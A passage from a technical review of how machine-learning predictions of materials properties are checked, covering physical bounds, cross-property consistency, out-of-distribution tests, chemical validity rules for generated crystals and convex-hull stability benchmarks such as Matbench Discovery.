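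Language models break the limits in other ways. *SCALAR* (Polat, Serpedin and colleagues, 2026) asked several models for the densities and volumes of nanoparticles and counted violations such as negative densities. Prompting the models to reason step by step often reduced these violations but frequently made the answers less consistent or left them in an unusable format. In *What do Large Language Models know about materials?* (2025), small language models always gave a melting point for helium, although helium never freezes at normal pressure. An answer of 1 kelvin would pass every numerical limit even though no number is correct.

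### Bounds from other properties

Other properties of the same material can set much tighter limits. The shear modulus of a material made of many randomly oriented grains must lie between the Reuss and Voigt averages of its single-crystal constants. If C11, C12 and C44 are 168, 121 and 75 GPa, close to the values for copper, the Reuss and Voigt averages are 40 and 54 GPa. A separate model's prediction of 60 GPa is inconsistent with these constants, even though 60 GPa is an ordinary value for a metal. For a cubic crystal, the two averages of the bulk modulus are identical, so the constants determine it exactly.

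The bounds assume randomly oriented grains and no pores. Rolling a metal sheet lines up its grains, so its measured stiffness along one direction can fall outside the bounds. A simpler bound is that, in any tensile test, the greatest stress a sample withstands cannot be less than the stress at which it first deforms permanently.

### Two predictions that contradict each other

For a solid that is equally stiff in all directions, the bulk modulus K and shear modulus G determine Young's modulus E and Poisson's ratio ν:

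E = 9KG/(3K + G) and ν = E/(2G) − 1.

Suppose three separate models predict K = 120, G = 50 and E = 155 GPa for an alloy. None of these values looks unusual by itself, but K and G together imply that E is 132 GPa, while E and G together give a Poisson's ratio of 0.55, above the limit of 0.5. Calculating K from E and G gives −517 GPa, which describes a solid that expands when squeezed. E can never exceed 3G in a stable solid of this kind, so E or G must be wrong whatever the value of K. Either lowering E to 132 GPa or raising G to 60 GPa would remove the contradiction, so we cannot tell from these values alone which one is wrong.

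Manoj and colleagues divide a mismatch by its expected uncertainty and treat a ratio above 3 as proof of a wrong value. If the typical errors in K, G and E are 10, 5 and 15 GPa, the expected uncertainty in the mismatch is about 19 GPa. The mismatch here is 23 GPa, so the ratio is only 1.2. Ordinary errors in three reasonable models are therefore enough to produce a combination of values that no material could have.

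The usual way to keep related properties consistent is to predict some of them and calculate the rest. Ayirizia, K C and Muñoz San Martín (2026), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Refractory Alloy Design*, trained models for K and G on heat-resistant alloys and calculated E and ν from the formulas, so these four values always agree. They also trained separate models for C11 and C12, which determine K in a cubic crystal, so the K calculated from these can still contradict the predicted K. Their reference values for hardness came from an empirical formula, so a low error shows agreement with the formula but not necessarily with a hardness test.

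Calculating one property from others need not reduce accuracy. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Lattice-to-Total Thermal Conductivity Ratio*, predicted the heat carried by vibrations and by electrons separately, then added the two. The sum was as accurate as a model trained directly on the total, with an R² above 0.8 for both. Adding the parts also keeps the total from falling below either one.

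### The expected direction of change

Metamorphic testing is a method from software engineering for programs whose correct output is unknown. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect and checks the change in the output. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) gives the condition for an output that should not fall:

f(φ(x)) ≥ f(x) − ε,

where x is the input, φ is the change and ε is a tolerance. For a model of an alloy's strength, φ could reduce the grain size from 40 to 10 micrometres. The Hall–Petch relation, σ = σ₀ + kD^(−1/2), links the yield strength σ to the grain size D, and this change should double its second term.

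The relation must hold for the input being tested, and *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) makes this condition part of the test. Many metals harden as their grains shrink but soften again below about 10 nanometres, and the band gap of most semiconductors narrows on heating, but that of lead telluride widens. A model that ignores the changed input also passes a test that only rules out changes in the wrong direction, because its prediction stays the same, so the tester should check the size of the change too.

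### Finding errors in the data

Predictions for related properties can also expose errors in the reference data. Verpoort, MacDonald and Conduit (2018), in *Materials data validation and imputation with an artificial neural network*, used them to check a commercial alloy database. Every property was both an input and an output of their network, but the network could not use a property's recorded value to predict that same property. Where a value was missing, the program started from the average and repeatedly refined the estimate. To find likely errors, they trained a group of such networks and divided the gap between the recorded and predicted values by the spread of the networks' predictions.

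The correlations between properties mattered most for yield stress, which depends strongly on heat treatment. With composition alone, the relative error was 0.349. Adding elongation, the amount a sample stretches before it breaks, reduced it to 0.092, and adding the heat treatment reduced it to 0.052. The database's own fitted model had an error of 0.072.

The researchers checked the most suspicious entries against primary sources and confirmed twenty errors. For one aluminium alloy, the database listed a yield stress of 51 megapascals (MPa), the network predicted 124 and the primary source gave 120. For a nickel alloy, the database listed 223 MPa and the network predicted 278, but the true value was at least 550. The prediction helped identify the error but was also much too low.

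Of the 20 densities flagged as most suspicious, 7 were wrong, 7 were right and 6 could not be checked for lack of a source. The list of confirmed errors may itself contain a mistake, since it gives a tool steel a density of 8.9 grams per cubic centimetre, which is far too high for a steel and identical to the value for the copper–nickel alloy in the row above.

Manoj and colleagues found a similar rate of false alarms when they used a model to audit 232 values of an optical property. The model flagged 20 values, about half of which were legitimate. They conclude that a model cannot distinguish an error from a real anomaly, so it should only rank values for review. Relations between properties can also indicate the cause of an error. In one paper's data, two constants implied that a third should be 103 picometres per volt, but the stored value was 10.73, suggesting a tenfold unit error.

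Published values for the same sample can also contradict each other. The figure of merit ZT of a thermoelectric material, which turns heat into electricity, is S²σT/κ, where S is the voltage produced per degree, σ the electrical conductivity, T the temperature and κ the thermal conductivity. Ryu, Son and colleagues (2025), in *A High-Quality Thermoelectric Material Database with Self-Consistent ZT Filtering*, recalculated ZT from the other properties reported for 355 samples and kept 272. One published peak ZT of 2.4 was 2.0 when recalculated. Another fell from 1.5 to 1.07 because the published ZT curve extended to higher temperatures than the measurements of the other properties.

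Errors like these distort the evaluation of models. Manoj and colleagues made 15% of the values in an artificial dataset wrong and found that cleaning the training data reduced a model's true error by 22%. On uncleaned test data, the reduction appeared to be 16%, and the model's error appeared almost twice as large as it was, both with and without cleaning the training data.

### Distance from the training data

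A prediction can pass every check so far and still be a guess if the training data contained nothing like the material. One way to check for this is to describe each material by a list of numbers, such as the proportions of its elements and the arrangement of neighbouring atoms, and measure its distance from the closest training materials. The element counts that would have revealed the problem with krypton are a simpler version of this check.

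However, error does not simply increase with distance. Dale, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Active Learning Fails*, removed every compound containing a particular element from the training data and tested the model on those compounds. The table gives the average errors, in eV per atom for formation energy and in eV for band gap.

| Property | Element left out | Error on familiar compounds | Error on compounds of that element | R² on compounds of that element |
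|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formation energy | fluorine | 0.036 | 1.091 | −0.64 |
| Formation energy | iron | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.99 |
| Band gap | fluorine | 0.137 | 1.244 | −7.07 |
| Band gap | iron | 0.155 | 0.171 | 0.03 |

Without fluorine in the training data, the error grew 30-fold for formation energy and 9-fold for band gap. Without iron it hardly grew, probably because iron resembles other metals in the data. But the small error for the band gaps of iron compounds is misleading, because an R² of 0.03 means the model did barely better than always predicting their average.

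Prediction errors for an element missing from the training data depend partly on how the network represents that element. *Element priors and target support shape chemical transfer in materials graph networks* (Zhao and Li, 2026) compared several representations. When each element had its own separate input, the error in formation energy for unseen oxygen was 2.83 eV per atom. A network with no information about which elements were present had a lower error, 0.92 eV per atom, because its predictions did not depend on an input that training had never adjusted.

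Adding two structures that contained the missing element cut the errors for hydrogen and fluorine by more than 75%, and adding ten brought the errors for all six elements tested below 0.2 eV per atom. That is still large compared with the roughly 0.04 eV per atom in the table for familiar compounds, but the improvement suggests that a handful of new DFT calculations is worth running before screening an unfamiliar family.

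A model that uses only the formula also cannot detect an unusual structure. Tian, Walsh and colleagues (2022) found in *What Information is Necessary and Sufficient to Predict Materials Properties* that such models predicted most properties of stable compounds nearly as well as models that also used the structure. The gap was often larger for unstable compounds.

### Ensembles and calibrated intervals

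Another warning sign is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same task from different random starting points or different samples of the data. If their predictions for a material differ widely, none of them is reliable for that material. Close agreement is weaker evidence that the predictions are right, because models whose training data have the same gaps can all make the same mistake.

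The spread also needs calibration, which means scaling it to match the size of the actual errors. Dale and colleagues found that calibrating the spread on familiar compounds could make it less accurate for unfamiliar ones. When they used calibrated uncertainties to choose which new materials to add to the training data, the model generally improved no faster than with random choices.

Conformal prediction turns any model's output into an interval. Suppose a developer holds back 99 materials and measures the model's error on each. The 90th smallest error becomes the margin. If it is 0.3 eV, a predicted band gap of 1.5 eV becomes an interval from 1.2 to 1.8 eV, and such intervals contain the true value at least 90% of the time.

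*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains two limits of that guarantee. It applies only if new materials come from the same population as the held-back ones, which is not the case for a new chemical family. It also holds only on average, so the intervals could cover 98% of narrow band gaps and 60% of wide ones. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) examines the second limit and notes that an earlier comparison of methods for materials looked only at average coverage.

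Intervals without such a guarantee can be too narrow even for familiar materials. Ayirizia and colleagues predicted 90% intervals directly for 59 test alloys from the same dataset as the training alloys. These intervals contained between 78% and 90% of the true values, depending on the property.

### Holding out whole families

Ordinary test sets consist of randomly chosen materials, most of which have close relatives in the training data. Holding out whole families gives a more realistic estimate of a model's accuracy in discovery. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, built 1,375 such tests from six datasets, including band gaps, shear moduli and superconducting temperatures. For some tests, a program grouped the materials by local atomic arrangement and left out one group at a time. None of the 12 models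 they compared was best throughout, and older networks remained competitive. For most datasets, the researchers chose the number of groups that made the errors largest, so these tests are closer to a worst case than to a typical search.

In *MOTIF*, Jang, Yun and colleagues (2026) predicted the band gaps of layered perovskites with organic molecules absent from the training data. They selected input features by holding out families within the training data. Families proposed by a language model gave more robust predictions than those defined by experts or automatic clustering.

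More records do not necessarily make a model better at predicting the properties of unfamiliar materials. *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction* (2026) tested this on a database of optical measurements as it grew, holding out one material at a time. Success on the held-out materials tracked the number of distinct materials in the database, not the number of records. With an early version of the database, dominated by barium titanate, the model beat a simple baseline on only one of four held-out materials.

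*Known Unknowns* (2025) distinguishes tests that hold out families of materials from tests that hold out extreme property values. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that one method designed for extrapolation had an error of 0.099 eV per atom for unseen host structures but 0.205 eV per atom for formation energies beyond the training range.

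### When a record looks like a mistake

Comparing a prediction with the range of known measurements is the loosest check, and it conflicts with the search for better materials, which looks for values beyond that range. Manoj and colleagues found an entry of 110 picometres per volt for cadmium telluride, whose source paper gave 15.5. The software had mistaken the label of a crystal direction, ⟨110⟩, for the measurement. In their artificial data, 15% of all values were wrong, including 89% of the twenty largest, which means that ranking materials by such data puts mistakes at the top of the list.

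A strict range of allowed values would have excluded real discoveries. Many physicists once expected superconductivity to stop at about 30 kelvin, but in 1987 a copper oxide reached 93 kelvin. Some models have such a limit built in. *Robust model benchmarking and bias-imbalance in data-driven materials science* (De Breuck, Evans and Rignanese, 2021) replaces any prediction far outside the training range with a random value inside it. This protects the average of its 125 networks from numerical failures, but it also prevents the ensemble from predicting a genuine record that far out. A random forest averages training values, so it cannot predict a value above the largest one.

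Empirical rules cause the same difficulty. In most metals, the Wiedemann–Franz law, κₑρ = LT, links the thermal conductivity due to electrons (κₑ) to the electrical resistivity (ρ), with L = 2.44 × 10⁻⁸ watt-ohms per kelvin squared. If the law holds, ZT cannot exceed S²/L, which is 1.64 for a material with S = 200 microvolts per kelvin. A higher predicted ZT may be an error, but *A computationally efficient approach for predicting the transport properties of transition-metal alloys* (2026) notes that L varies between materials. In the simulations in *Optimizing thermoelectric performance of graphene antidot lattices* (2025), the high ZT of perforated graphene comes partly from a strong violation of the law.

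Manoj and colleagues therefore reject values that break exact relations and hold those that break empirical ones for review. Whether to filter more strictly depends on how many candidates a laboratory can test. Suppose 10 of 10,000 candidates would break a record, and a model finds all 10 but also wrongly predicts records for 100 others. A plausibility filter that removes 90 of the false records and 5 of the real ones leaves 15 candidates, a third of them real. A laboratory that can test only 15 would do better with the filter, because 15 taken at random from the unfiltered list would include one or two real records. A laboratory that can test all 110 would lose half of the real records by filtering.

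## Chemical rules for compositions and crystal structures

Calculating the stability of a generated crystal with DFT takes far more computing than generating it, so developers first run a fast test of whether the crystal is "valid". The usual test applies two chemical rules to the formula and then checks the structure for overlapping atoms.

### Testing the formula

Most developers test the formula with SMACT, an open-source Python package. SMACT works with oxidation states, the charges that atoms would have if every bond handed its electrons entirely to the more electronegative atom, the one that attracts electrons more strongly. The program lists the allowed oxidation states of each element and tries every combination, with one state per element. A formula passes if at least one combination meets both conditions:

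Σ n_i q_i = 0, and χ_positive < χ_negative for every pair of oppositely charged elements,

where n_i is the number of atoms of element i in the formula, q_i is its oxidation state and χ is electronegativity.

Magnesium chloride, MgCl₂, passes both conditions because magnesium at +2 balances two chlorines at −1, and chlorine has the higher electronegativity (3.16 against 1.31). MgCl₃ fails because three chlorines at −1 would need magnesium at +3, which is not an allowed oxidation state. Giving chlorine a positive charge doesn't help, because magnesium would then have to be negative despite its lower electronegativity.

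Magnetite, Fe₃O₄, is a common iron ore, but it also fails SMACT's standard test. Its four oxygens at −2 require a total of +8 from three iron atoms, or an average of +8/3 each. The real crystal has one iron at +2 and two at +3, but the standard test allows only one oxidation state per element. SMACT's *Changelog* (2026) lists support for such mixed-valence compounds among the additions in version 4.0.0, released in March. According to SMACT's *Using validity*, magnetite passes when the user switches this option on. The option is off by default.

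According to SMACT's source code, the option covers only 24 elements. Lead is not one of them, so the pigment red lead (Pb₃O₄), which contains lead at +2 and +4, would fail even with the option on. The program also returns a fail without completing the check if it would have to try more than a million combinations. If iron had five allowed states, a formula with nine iron atoms would exceed that limit.

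### Testing the structure

The structure passes if no two atoms are closer than 0.5 Å and the unit cell has a volume of at least 0.1 Å³. These limits exclude only the worst failures. The shortest bond in any ordinary substance, the one in a hydrogen molecule, is 0.74 Å long, and most bonds in inorganic crystals are about 2 Å or longer. Iron atoms on a cubic grid 0.51 Å apart would pass both tests with a density of about 700 grams per cubic centimetre, some 90 times that of real iron.

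A better check scales the minimum distance to the size of the atoms, for example by requiring any two atoms to be separated by at least 70% of the sum of their covalent radii. For magnesium and oxygen this gives 1.45 Å, compared with an actual distance of 2.11 Å in magnesium oxide. The 70% cutoff is a choice, and some real bonds are shorter than it allows. Many uranium compounds contain uranium–oxygen bonds of about 1.8 Å, slightly below the 1.83 Å minimum.

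### Real compounds that fail and doubtful ones that pass

The standard benchmark for crystal generators is MP-20, a set of 45,229 crystals from the Materials Project with at most 20 atoms in the smallest repeating cell. Karmush, Brandenburg and colleagues (2026) report in *SymADiT* that only about 90% of MP-20's training crystals pass the formula test, so they do not use it to filter generated crystals. Mastej, Detrattanawichai and colleagues (2026) found a pass rate of 94.6% in *Chemical filters for ultra-high-throughput materials screening and generation*. The difference probably comes from the list of oxidation states, since SMACT has replaced its 2014 default with a list based on the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a collection of published crystal structures.

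Some compounds with ordinary chemistry also fail. Lanthanum hexaboride (LaB₆), which is used in electron microscopes, fails because lanthanum at +3 would leave each boron with a charge of −½. Table sugar, an example in SMACT's documentation, fails because its hydrogen and oxygen already balance, so carbon would need a charge of zero, which the default list excludes.

SMACT also accepts some implausible formulas. It automatically passes any formula that contains only metals, because oxidation states mean little in an alloy. Mg₇Fe₅ passes, although magnesium and iron form no compound under ordinary conditions. The rules are also loose for formulas that contain non-metals. When the package lists the allowed combinations of caesium, lead and iodine, it returns the well-known compound CsPbI₃ but also Cs₅PbI, in which lead has a charge of −4. The charges balance and the more electronegative elements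 carry the negative charges, but lead is very rarely found in that state.

A failure can therefore mean an error or unusual chemistry. *Learning the Chronology of Materials Discovery for Synthesizability Prediction* (2026) applies SMACT to every combination of two or three elements with up to eight atoms of each, about 50 million formulas. It allows for both possibilities by labelling formulas that fail "Unlikely" if they are absent from the Materials Project and "Interesting" if they are present.

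### Using the frequency of oxidation states

The basic test treats an oxidation state seen in thousands of compounds the same as one seen in three. Mastej and colleagues made the test adjustable by counting how often each state occurs in the ICSD. The user sets a threshold θ, and a state is allowed only if it accounts for at least that fraction of the element's recorded occurrences. They applied the test to 10,000 formulas from each of six generators. The table shows the percentage that passed for three of the generators and for MP-20. In every column after the first, a state must also occur in at least three ICSD entries.

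| Source of formulas | Basic rules | θ = 0.05 | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP-20 | 94.6 | 78.1 | 73.6 | 59.7 |
| ADiT | 94.8 | 76.2 | 71.5 | 54.9 |
| MatterGen | 92.5 | 60.7 | 56.4 | 47.7 |
| CDVAE | 95.6 | 59.3 | 53.4 | 41.8 |

CDVAE, an early diffusion model, does better than its training data under the basic rules but does worst under the strictest setting. It has learned to balance charges, but its crystals rely on rare oxidation states much more often than known crystals do, which the basic test does not detect.

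The strictest setting excludes too much to be a test of what is possible. It leaves 81 of the 93 elements with exactly one oxidation state and the other 12 with none, so any compound of those 12 with a non-metal fails. Mastej and colleagues therefore describe the stricter settings as measures of how common the chemistry is, not as definitions of validity. They add that compounds with rare oxidation states tend to be harder to make but are the target of some searches.

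In their test on perovskites, compounds with the formula ABX₃, going from the loosest setting to the strictest cut the number of possible oxides and halides from 11,091 to 781, a factor of 14. The share of experimentally reported perovskites that passed fell from 90.7% to 34.9%, a factor of 2.6. Reported perovskites are therefore about five times more concentrated among the formulas that remain, but the strictest setting rejects nearly two thirds of them.

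### The staged test in LeMat-GenBench

Betala, Gleason and colleagues (2025), in *LEMAT-GENBENCH*, designed a validity test that rejects fewer real materials. It is part of a public benchmark for crystal generators, released in December 2025. The charge test has four stages, and a crystal moves to the next stage only if the current one cannot settle the matter:

1. The program passes the crystal as a metal if all its atoms are metals or if SMACT's metallicity score is at least 0.7. Examples in SMACT's *Using the metallicity module* include 0.91 for the alloy Ni₃Ti, 0.46 for Fe₂O₃ and 0.17 for SiO₂.
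2. For other crystals, the program tries to assign an oxidation state to each atom from the structure itself.
3. This can fail if the atoms are far from their relaxed positions. The program then looks for any balanced combination of states that occur in the ICSD or in LeMat-Bulk, a database of about 5 million calculated crystals.
4. If there is none, the program tries every state ever recorded for each element, however unusual. The crystal passes if a balanced combination exists in which the more electronegative elements tend to have the lower charges.

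In the third stage the program also scores each combination by the geometric mean of its atoms' state frequencies. If one atom is in a state that makes up 90% of its element's occurrences and two atoms are each in a state that makes up 40%, the score is (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4)^(1/3), or 0.52. The score does not affect the result unless the user sets a minimum.

Betala and colleagues also raised the minimum distance between atoms to 0.7 Å and limited the density to 25 grams per cubic centimetre, slightly above that of osmium, the densest element. The density limit would reject the compressed iron in the earlier example. Two oxygen atoms 0.8 Å apart would still pass the distance check, although the bond in an oxygen molecule is 1.21 Å long.

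On samples from LeMat-Bulk, SMACT passed 82.7% of structures and the new test passed 94.3%. Many of the structures that only the new test passed contain boron or rare-earth elements. The paper's reported false-positive rate of about 1% is the share of structures that SMACT passed and the new test rejected. A false-positive rate should measure how often the test passes impossible crystals, which a sample of database structures cannot show. Measuring it would take a set of crystals known to be wrong, such as real ones with an element swapped or an atom removed.

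### Bond-valence sums

A formula test cannot detect a correct formula with the wrong geometry. Bond-valence sums check the two together. Each bond has a valence that falls as the bond gets longer,

s = exp[(R₀ − R)/0.37],

where R is the bond length in ångströms and R₀ is a tabulated length for that pair of elements. The valences of all the bonds around an atom should add up to the size of its oxidation state.

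In magnesium oxide, each magnesium has six oxygen neighbours at 2.106 Å, and the bond-valence parameter R₀ is 1.693 Å. Each bond has a valence of 0.33, so the bond-valence sum is 1.97, close to the expected 2. If a model made the bonds 5% too short, the sum would rise to 2.6, but the structure would still pass both the 0.5 Å distance limit and a limit scaled to atomic radii.

The sum can also distinguish between oxidation states of the same element, such as iron at +2 and +3, because the more highly charged atom has shorter bonds. The method depends on R₀ values fitted to known compounds, so it works best for oxides and halides and is of little use for alloys. It also needs a relaxed structure. Small errors in atomic positions change the sum considerably, so an unrelaxed crystal from a generative model may fail the check for that reason alone.

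### Pauling's rules

In 1929 Linus Pauling proposed five rules for the structures of ionic crystals. Under the first rule, the ratio of the positive ion's radius to the negative ion's determines how many negative ions surround each positive one. For magnesium and oxygen the ratio is 0.72/1.40, or 0.51, which is in the range for six neighbours (0.414 to 0.732). Under the second rule, each bond has a strength equal to the positive ion's charge divided by its number of neighbours, and the strengths of the bonds around a negative ion should add up to the size of its charge. In magnesium oxide each bond has a strength of 2/6, so the six bonds around an oxygen add up to 2, which matches its charge. The other three rules concern how the groups of atoms around positive ions share corners, edges and faces, and how many different atomic environments a crystal should contain.

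Pauling's rules were in textbooks for decades before anyone tested them systematically. George, Waroquiers and colleagues (2020) did so on about 5,000 known oxides in *The Limited Predictive Power of the Pauling Rules*, and only 13% satisfied the last four rules at once. A filter that required all four would reject 87% of these real materials.

Each rule may still be useful despite the low figure, because four independent rules that each held for 60% of oxides would all hold together for only 13%. A program could report the number of rules a structure breaks as a reason to examine it more closely. That number would depend on which atoms the program treats as neighbours, and the available algorithms for identifying neighbours do not always give the same result.

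### What current generators score

The table compares scores from an older and a newer version of the basic formula test with those from the LeMat-GenBench test, which also checks the structure. All values are percentages.

| Crystals | SMACT, Karmush and colleagues | SMACT, Mastej and colleagues | LeMat-GenBench, Betala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP-20 | about 90 | 94.6 | 96.9 (experimental entries only) |
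| MatterGen | 83.6 | 92.5 | 95.7 |
| DiffCSP | 81.9 | 90.8 | 95.7 |
| DiffCSP++ | 84.5 | 93.8 | 95.3 |
| ADiT | 90.4 | 94.8 | 90.6 |

MatterGen's score differs by 12 points between the first and last columns, so a validity score means little unless the version of the test is reported with it. The ranking of the models also changes between tests, with ADiT best on both formula tests and worst on the third test.

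The 0.5 Å and 0.1 Å³ limits barely distinguish models. In the comparison by Karmush and colleagues, at least 96.5% of the crystals from nine of the ten models passed, including all 10,000 from MatterGen. Failures still occur with other kinds of generator. On LeMat-GenBench, LLaMat3-CIF, a language model that writes crystals as text files, scored 15.4%, and Crystal-GFN, which builds crystals step by step, scored 51.7%.

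### Does validity predict stability?

The basic rules predict the stability of individual crystals poorly. Mastej and colleagues compared the energy above hull of generated crystals that passed the rules with that of crystals that failed. When they tested only charge neutrality, the medians differed by 0.011 eV per atom. At the strictest setting, the median was 0.063 eV for crystals that passed and 0.152 eV for those that failed. Even then, 35% of the crystals that failed were within 0.1 eV of the hull, a common cut-off for compounds that might be made, and 38% of those that passed were above that cut-off.

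Comparisons between models give conflicting evidence on whether formula validity predicts stability. Karmush and colleagues used DFT to calculate the stability of 500 new crystals from each of ten models. The number of stable crystals rose with the model's formula validity (correlation 0.85). However, the three models with the highest validity (OMatG, ADiT and SymADiT) were also among the four that most often reproduced training crystals. Staying close to known materials probably improves both validity and stability.

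In *Crystalite*, Hadži Veljković, Rosenthal and colleagues (2026) compared six models, using a learned potential to assess the stability of the crystals. In their results, formula validity is negatively correlated with the share of stable crystals. CrystalDiT had the lowest validity, at 67.3%, and the highest share of stable crystals, at 83.4%. Karmush and colleagues measured a validity of 84.3% for the same model, so the samples or settings must have differed.

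Crystals can pass validity checks and still be unstable. For LeMat-GenBench, Betala and colleagues included crystals made by placing charge-balanced formulas at random on known structure types. These scored 97.0% on validity, higher than any of the 12 generative models, but only 0.1% were stable, even though they had been screened with a learned potential. A further 15.8% were within 0.1 eV of the hull, compared with 36.0% for MatterGen.

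Stability can also improve while validity hardly changes. In *CrystalREPA*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained generators to imitate the internal representations of learned potentials. Averaged over ten learned potentials, the share of CrystalFlow's crystals within 0.1 eV of the hull rose from 41.2% to 50.5%, while validity rose from 84.9% to 86.1%.

### When the rule becomes a training target

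Some developers use the rules to shape what a model generates. Mastej and colleagues describe CrysVCD, which builds charge-balanced formulas by drawing each element's oxidation state from a fixed list. They also fine-tuned an existing generator, Chemeleon2, using pass-or-fail and graded versions of their own test as rewards. This steered the model towards more common oxidation states. Karmush and colleagues discourage atoms from being closer than 0.5 Å during training, which is the threshold in the standard test.

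A high pass rate from such a model is no longer independent evidence that it has learned chemistry. Developers can also get a high pass rate without any reward. *FAMILY SPACE* (Hua, King and Lin, 2026) shows this with a generator that lets the user choose the families of elements in a crystal. The table gives percentages for two choices of families and for a run that followed the proportions in the training data. The last column counts crystals that are stable, distinct from one another and absent from the reference database.

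| Requested elements | Valid | Stable | Stable, distinct and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the training data | 89.5 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Alkali metal and halogen, 1:1 | 99.9 | 13.6 | 0.7 |
| Rare earth and halogen, 1:3 | 91.2 | 7.9 | 5.0 |

An alkali metal at +1 always balances a halogen at −1, so almost every crystal in the second row was valid. But there are few such pairs, and over half of the crystals duplicated others. A smaller share of the rare-earth halides was valid, but they gave seven times as many stable new crystals.

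Hadži Veljković and colleagues argue that very high validity usually indicates overfitting, because the training data do not score 100%. A better target is the pass rate of known crystals under the same version of the test. A generator that scores far below this rate makes chemical mistakes, and one that scores far above it probably leaves out some of the chemistry found in real crystals.

Unlike rotational symmetry, a chemical rule built into a model can exclude real materials. If the rule is only applied as a filter after generation, a chemist can look through the rejected crystals and recover compounds like magnetite. A model trained to satisfy the rule rarely generates such compounds, so there is no list of rejected crystals to check.

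## Thermodynamic stability against competing compounds

A crystal's stability depends on the other compounds its atoms could form, so testing for stability requires the energies of those compounds as well as the energy of the crystal.

### Formation energy and the convex hull

A compound's formation energy is its energy per atom minus the energy per atom of the same atoms as pure elements. It is zero for the elements and negative for a compound that releases energy as it forms.

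Suppose that elements A and B form two compounds, AB with a formation energy of −0.50 eV per atom and A₃B with −0.30 eV per atom. The four atoms of A₃B have a total formation energy of −1.20 eV. The same atoms could instead form one unit of AB and leave two atoms of elemental A, for a total of −1.00 eV. A₃B is lower by 0.20 eV, or 0.05 eV per atom, so it will not decompose into AB and A.

Researchers usually make this comparison on a graph of formation energy against the fraction of B. Mixtures of A and AB lie on the straight line between the points for A and AB, which passes through −0.25 at the composition of A₃B. The convex hull is the lowest outline made of such lines, the shape of a string pulled tight under all the points. A₃B lies below the line from A to AB, so it is a corner of the hull and counts as stable. The energy above hull is the height of a compound's point above this outline.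 For three or more elements, flat surfaces replace the lines.

If a model's energy for A₃B is 0.06 eV too high, the point moves to −0.24, which is 0.01 above the line, and A₃B appears unstable instead of stable. An error in the competing compound's energy can have the same effect. If the model puts AB at −0.62 instead of −0.50, the line at A₃B's composition drops to −0.31, and A₃B is again 0.01 above it.

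A negative formation energy is not enough for stability. If AB₃ had a formation energy of −0.20, it would release energy when forming from the elements but still lie 0.05 above the line from AB to B. *Site-orbit masked twin-branch Transformer for symmetry-constrained crystal generation* (2026) reports DFT calculations in which generated crystals had both negative formation energies and sizeable energies above the hull.

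Karmush and colleagues follow the usual convention of calling a crystal stable if it lies on or below the hull and metastable if it lies up to 0.1 eV per atom above it. A candidate can lie below the hull because the hull includes only known compounds.

### Small errors and false positives

The distance to the hull is a small difference between large energies, and many candidates lie close to the boundary between stable and unstable. Suppose a laboratory screens 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are stable, with a model whose energies are always wrong by exactly 0.03 eV per atom, too high or too low equally often. If 200 of the unstable candidates lie within 0.03 eV per atom of the hull, the model will classify 100 of them as stable. If 40 of the stable candidates lie that close, it will miss 20. It then predicts 180 stable compounds, of which only 80 are stable. The model classifies 88% of the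 candidates correctly, but more than half of the compounds it predicts to be stable are not.

Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions*, call the region where a model's average error exceeds the distance to the hull the "triangle of peril". They also show that a model can become worse at selecting stable crystals even as its average error falls. Training an older network, CGCNN, on slightly distorted structures cut its average error from 0.138 to 0.113 eV per atom, but the share of its predicted stable crystals that were actually stable fell from 43.6% to 39.2%. Its predictions had become more concentrated around the hull, where a small error can change whether a crystal is classed as stable.

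### The Matbench Discovery test

Riebesell and colleagues built Matbench Discovery to imitate a search for new crystals. The training data are the October 2022 release of the Materials Project, about 154,000 crystals with their energies and the steps of their relaxations. The test data come from the WBM set, whose creators replaced elements in Materials Project crystals with chemically similar ones and relaxed the results with DFT. They did this five times, starting each later round partly from the stable crystals of the previous one, so the later crystals are less like the training data. Riebesell and colleagues removed duplicates and crystals that matched the training set, leaving 215,488, of which 32,942 (15.3%) lie on or below the Materials Project hull.

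The model has to predict each crystal's relaxed energy from its unrelaxed structure. It is not given the relaxed structure because finding that structure requires the DFT calculation that the model is meant to replace.

Precision is the share of predicted stable crystals that really are stable, and recall is the share of the stable crystals that the model finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

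The discovery acceleration factor (DAF) is the precision divided by 0.153, the share of stable crystals in the test set. It measures how many times more likely a selected crystal is to be stable than one picked at random. A perfect model would reach about 6.5.

The table shows five models from the Matbench Discovery leaderboard of 25 November 2026. The first three were trained on datasets much larger than the Materials Project.

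| Model | Average error (eV per atom) | Precision | F1 | DAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | 0.017 | 0.931 | 0.935 | 6.09 |
| ORB-v2 (larger training set) | 0.028 | 0.924 | 0.880 | 6.04 |
| MACE-MPA-0 | 0.028 | 0.853 | 0.852 | 5.58 |
| MACE-MP-0 | 0.057 | 0.577 | 0.669 | 3.78 |
| M3GNet | 0.075 | 0.441 | 0.569 | 2.88 |

These scores imply that M3GNet, released in 2022, wrongly classified about 33,500 crystals as stable, more than the number of stable crystals in the test. The current leader makes about 2,300 such mistakes and misses about 2,000 stable crystals. ORB-v2 and MACE-MPA-0 have the same average error and nearly the same recall, but MACE-MPA-0 has about twice as many false positives. Its predicted energies near the hull must therefore have larger errors or be too low more often.

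A laboratory that can check only some of the candidates should start with those the model places furthest below the hull, because an error there is less likely to change whether the material counts as stable. For one 2024 model, eqV2 S DeNS, the discovery acceleration factor (DAF) was 5.04 over the whole test set and 6.33 for the 10,000 crystals it ranked as most stable.

### A DFT hull or the model's own

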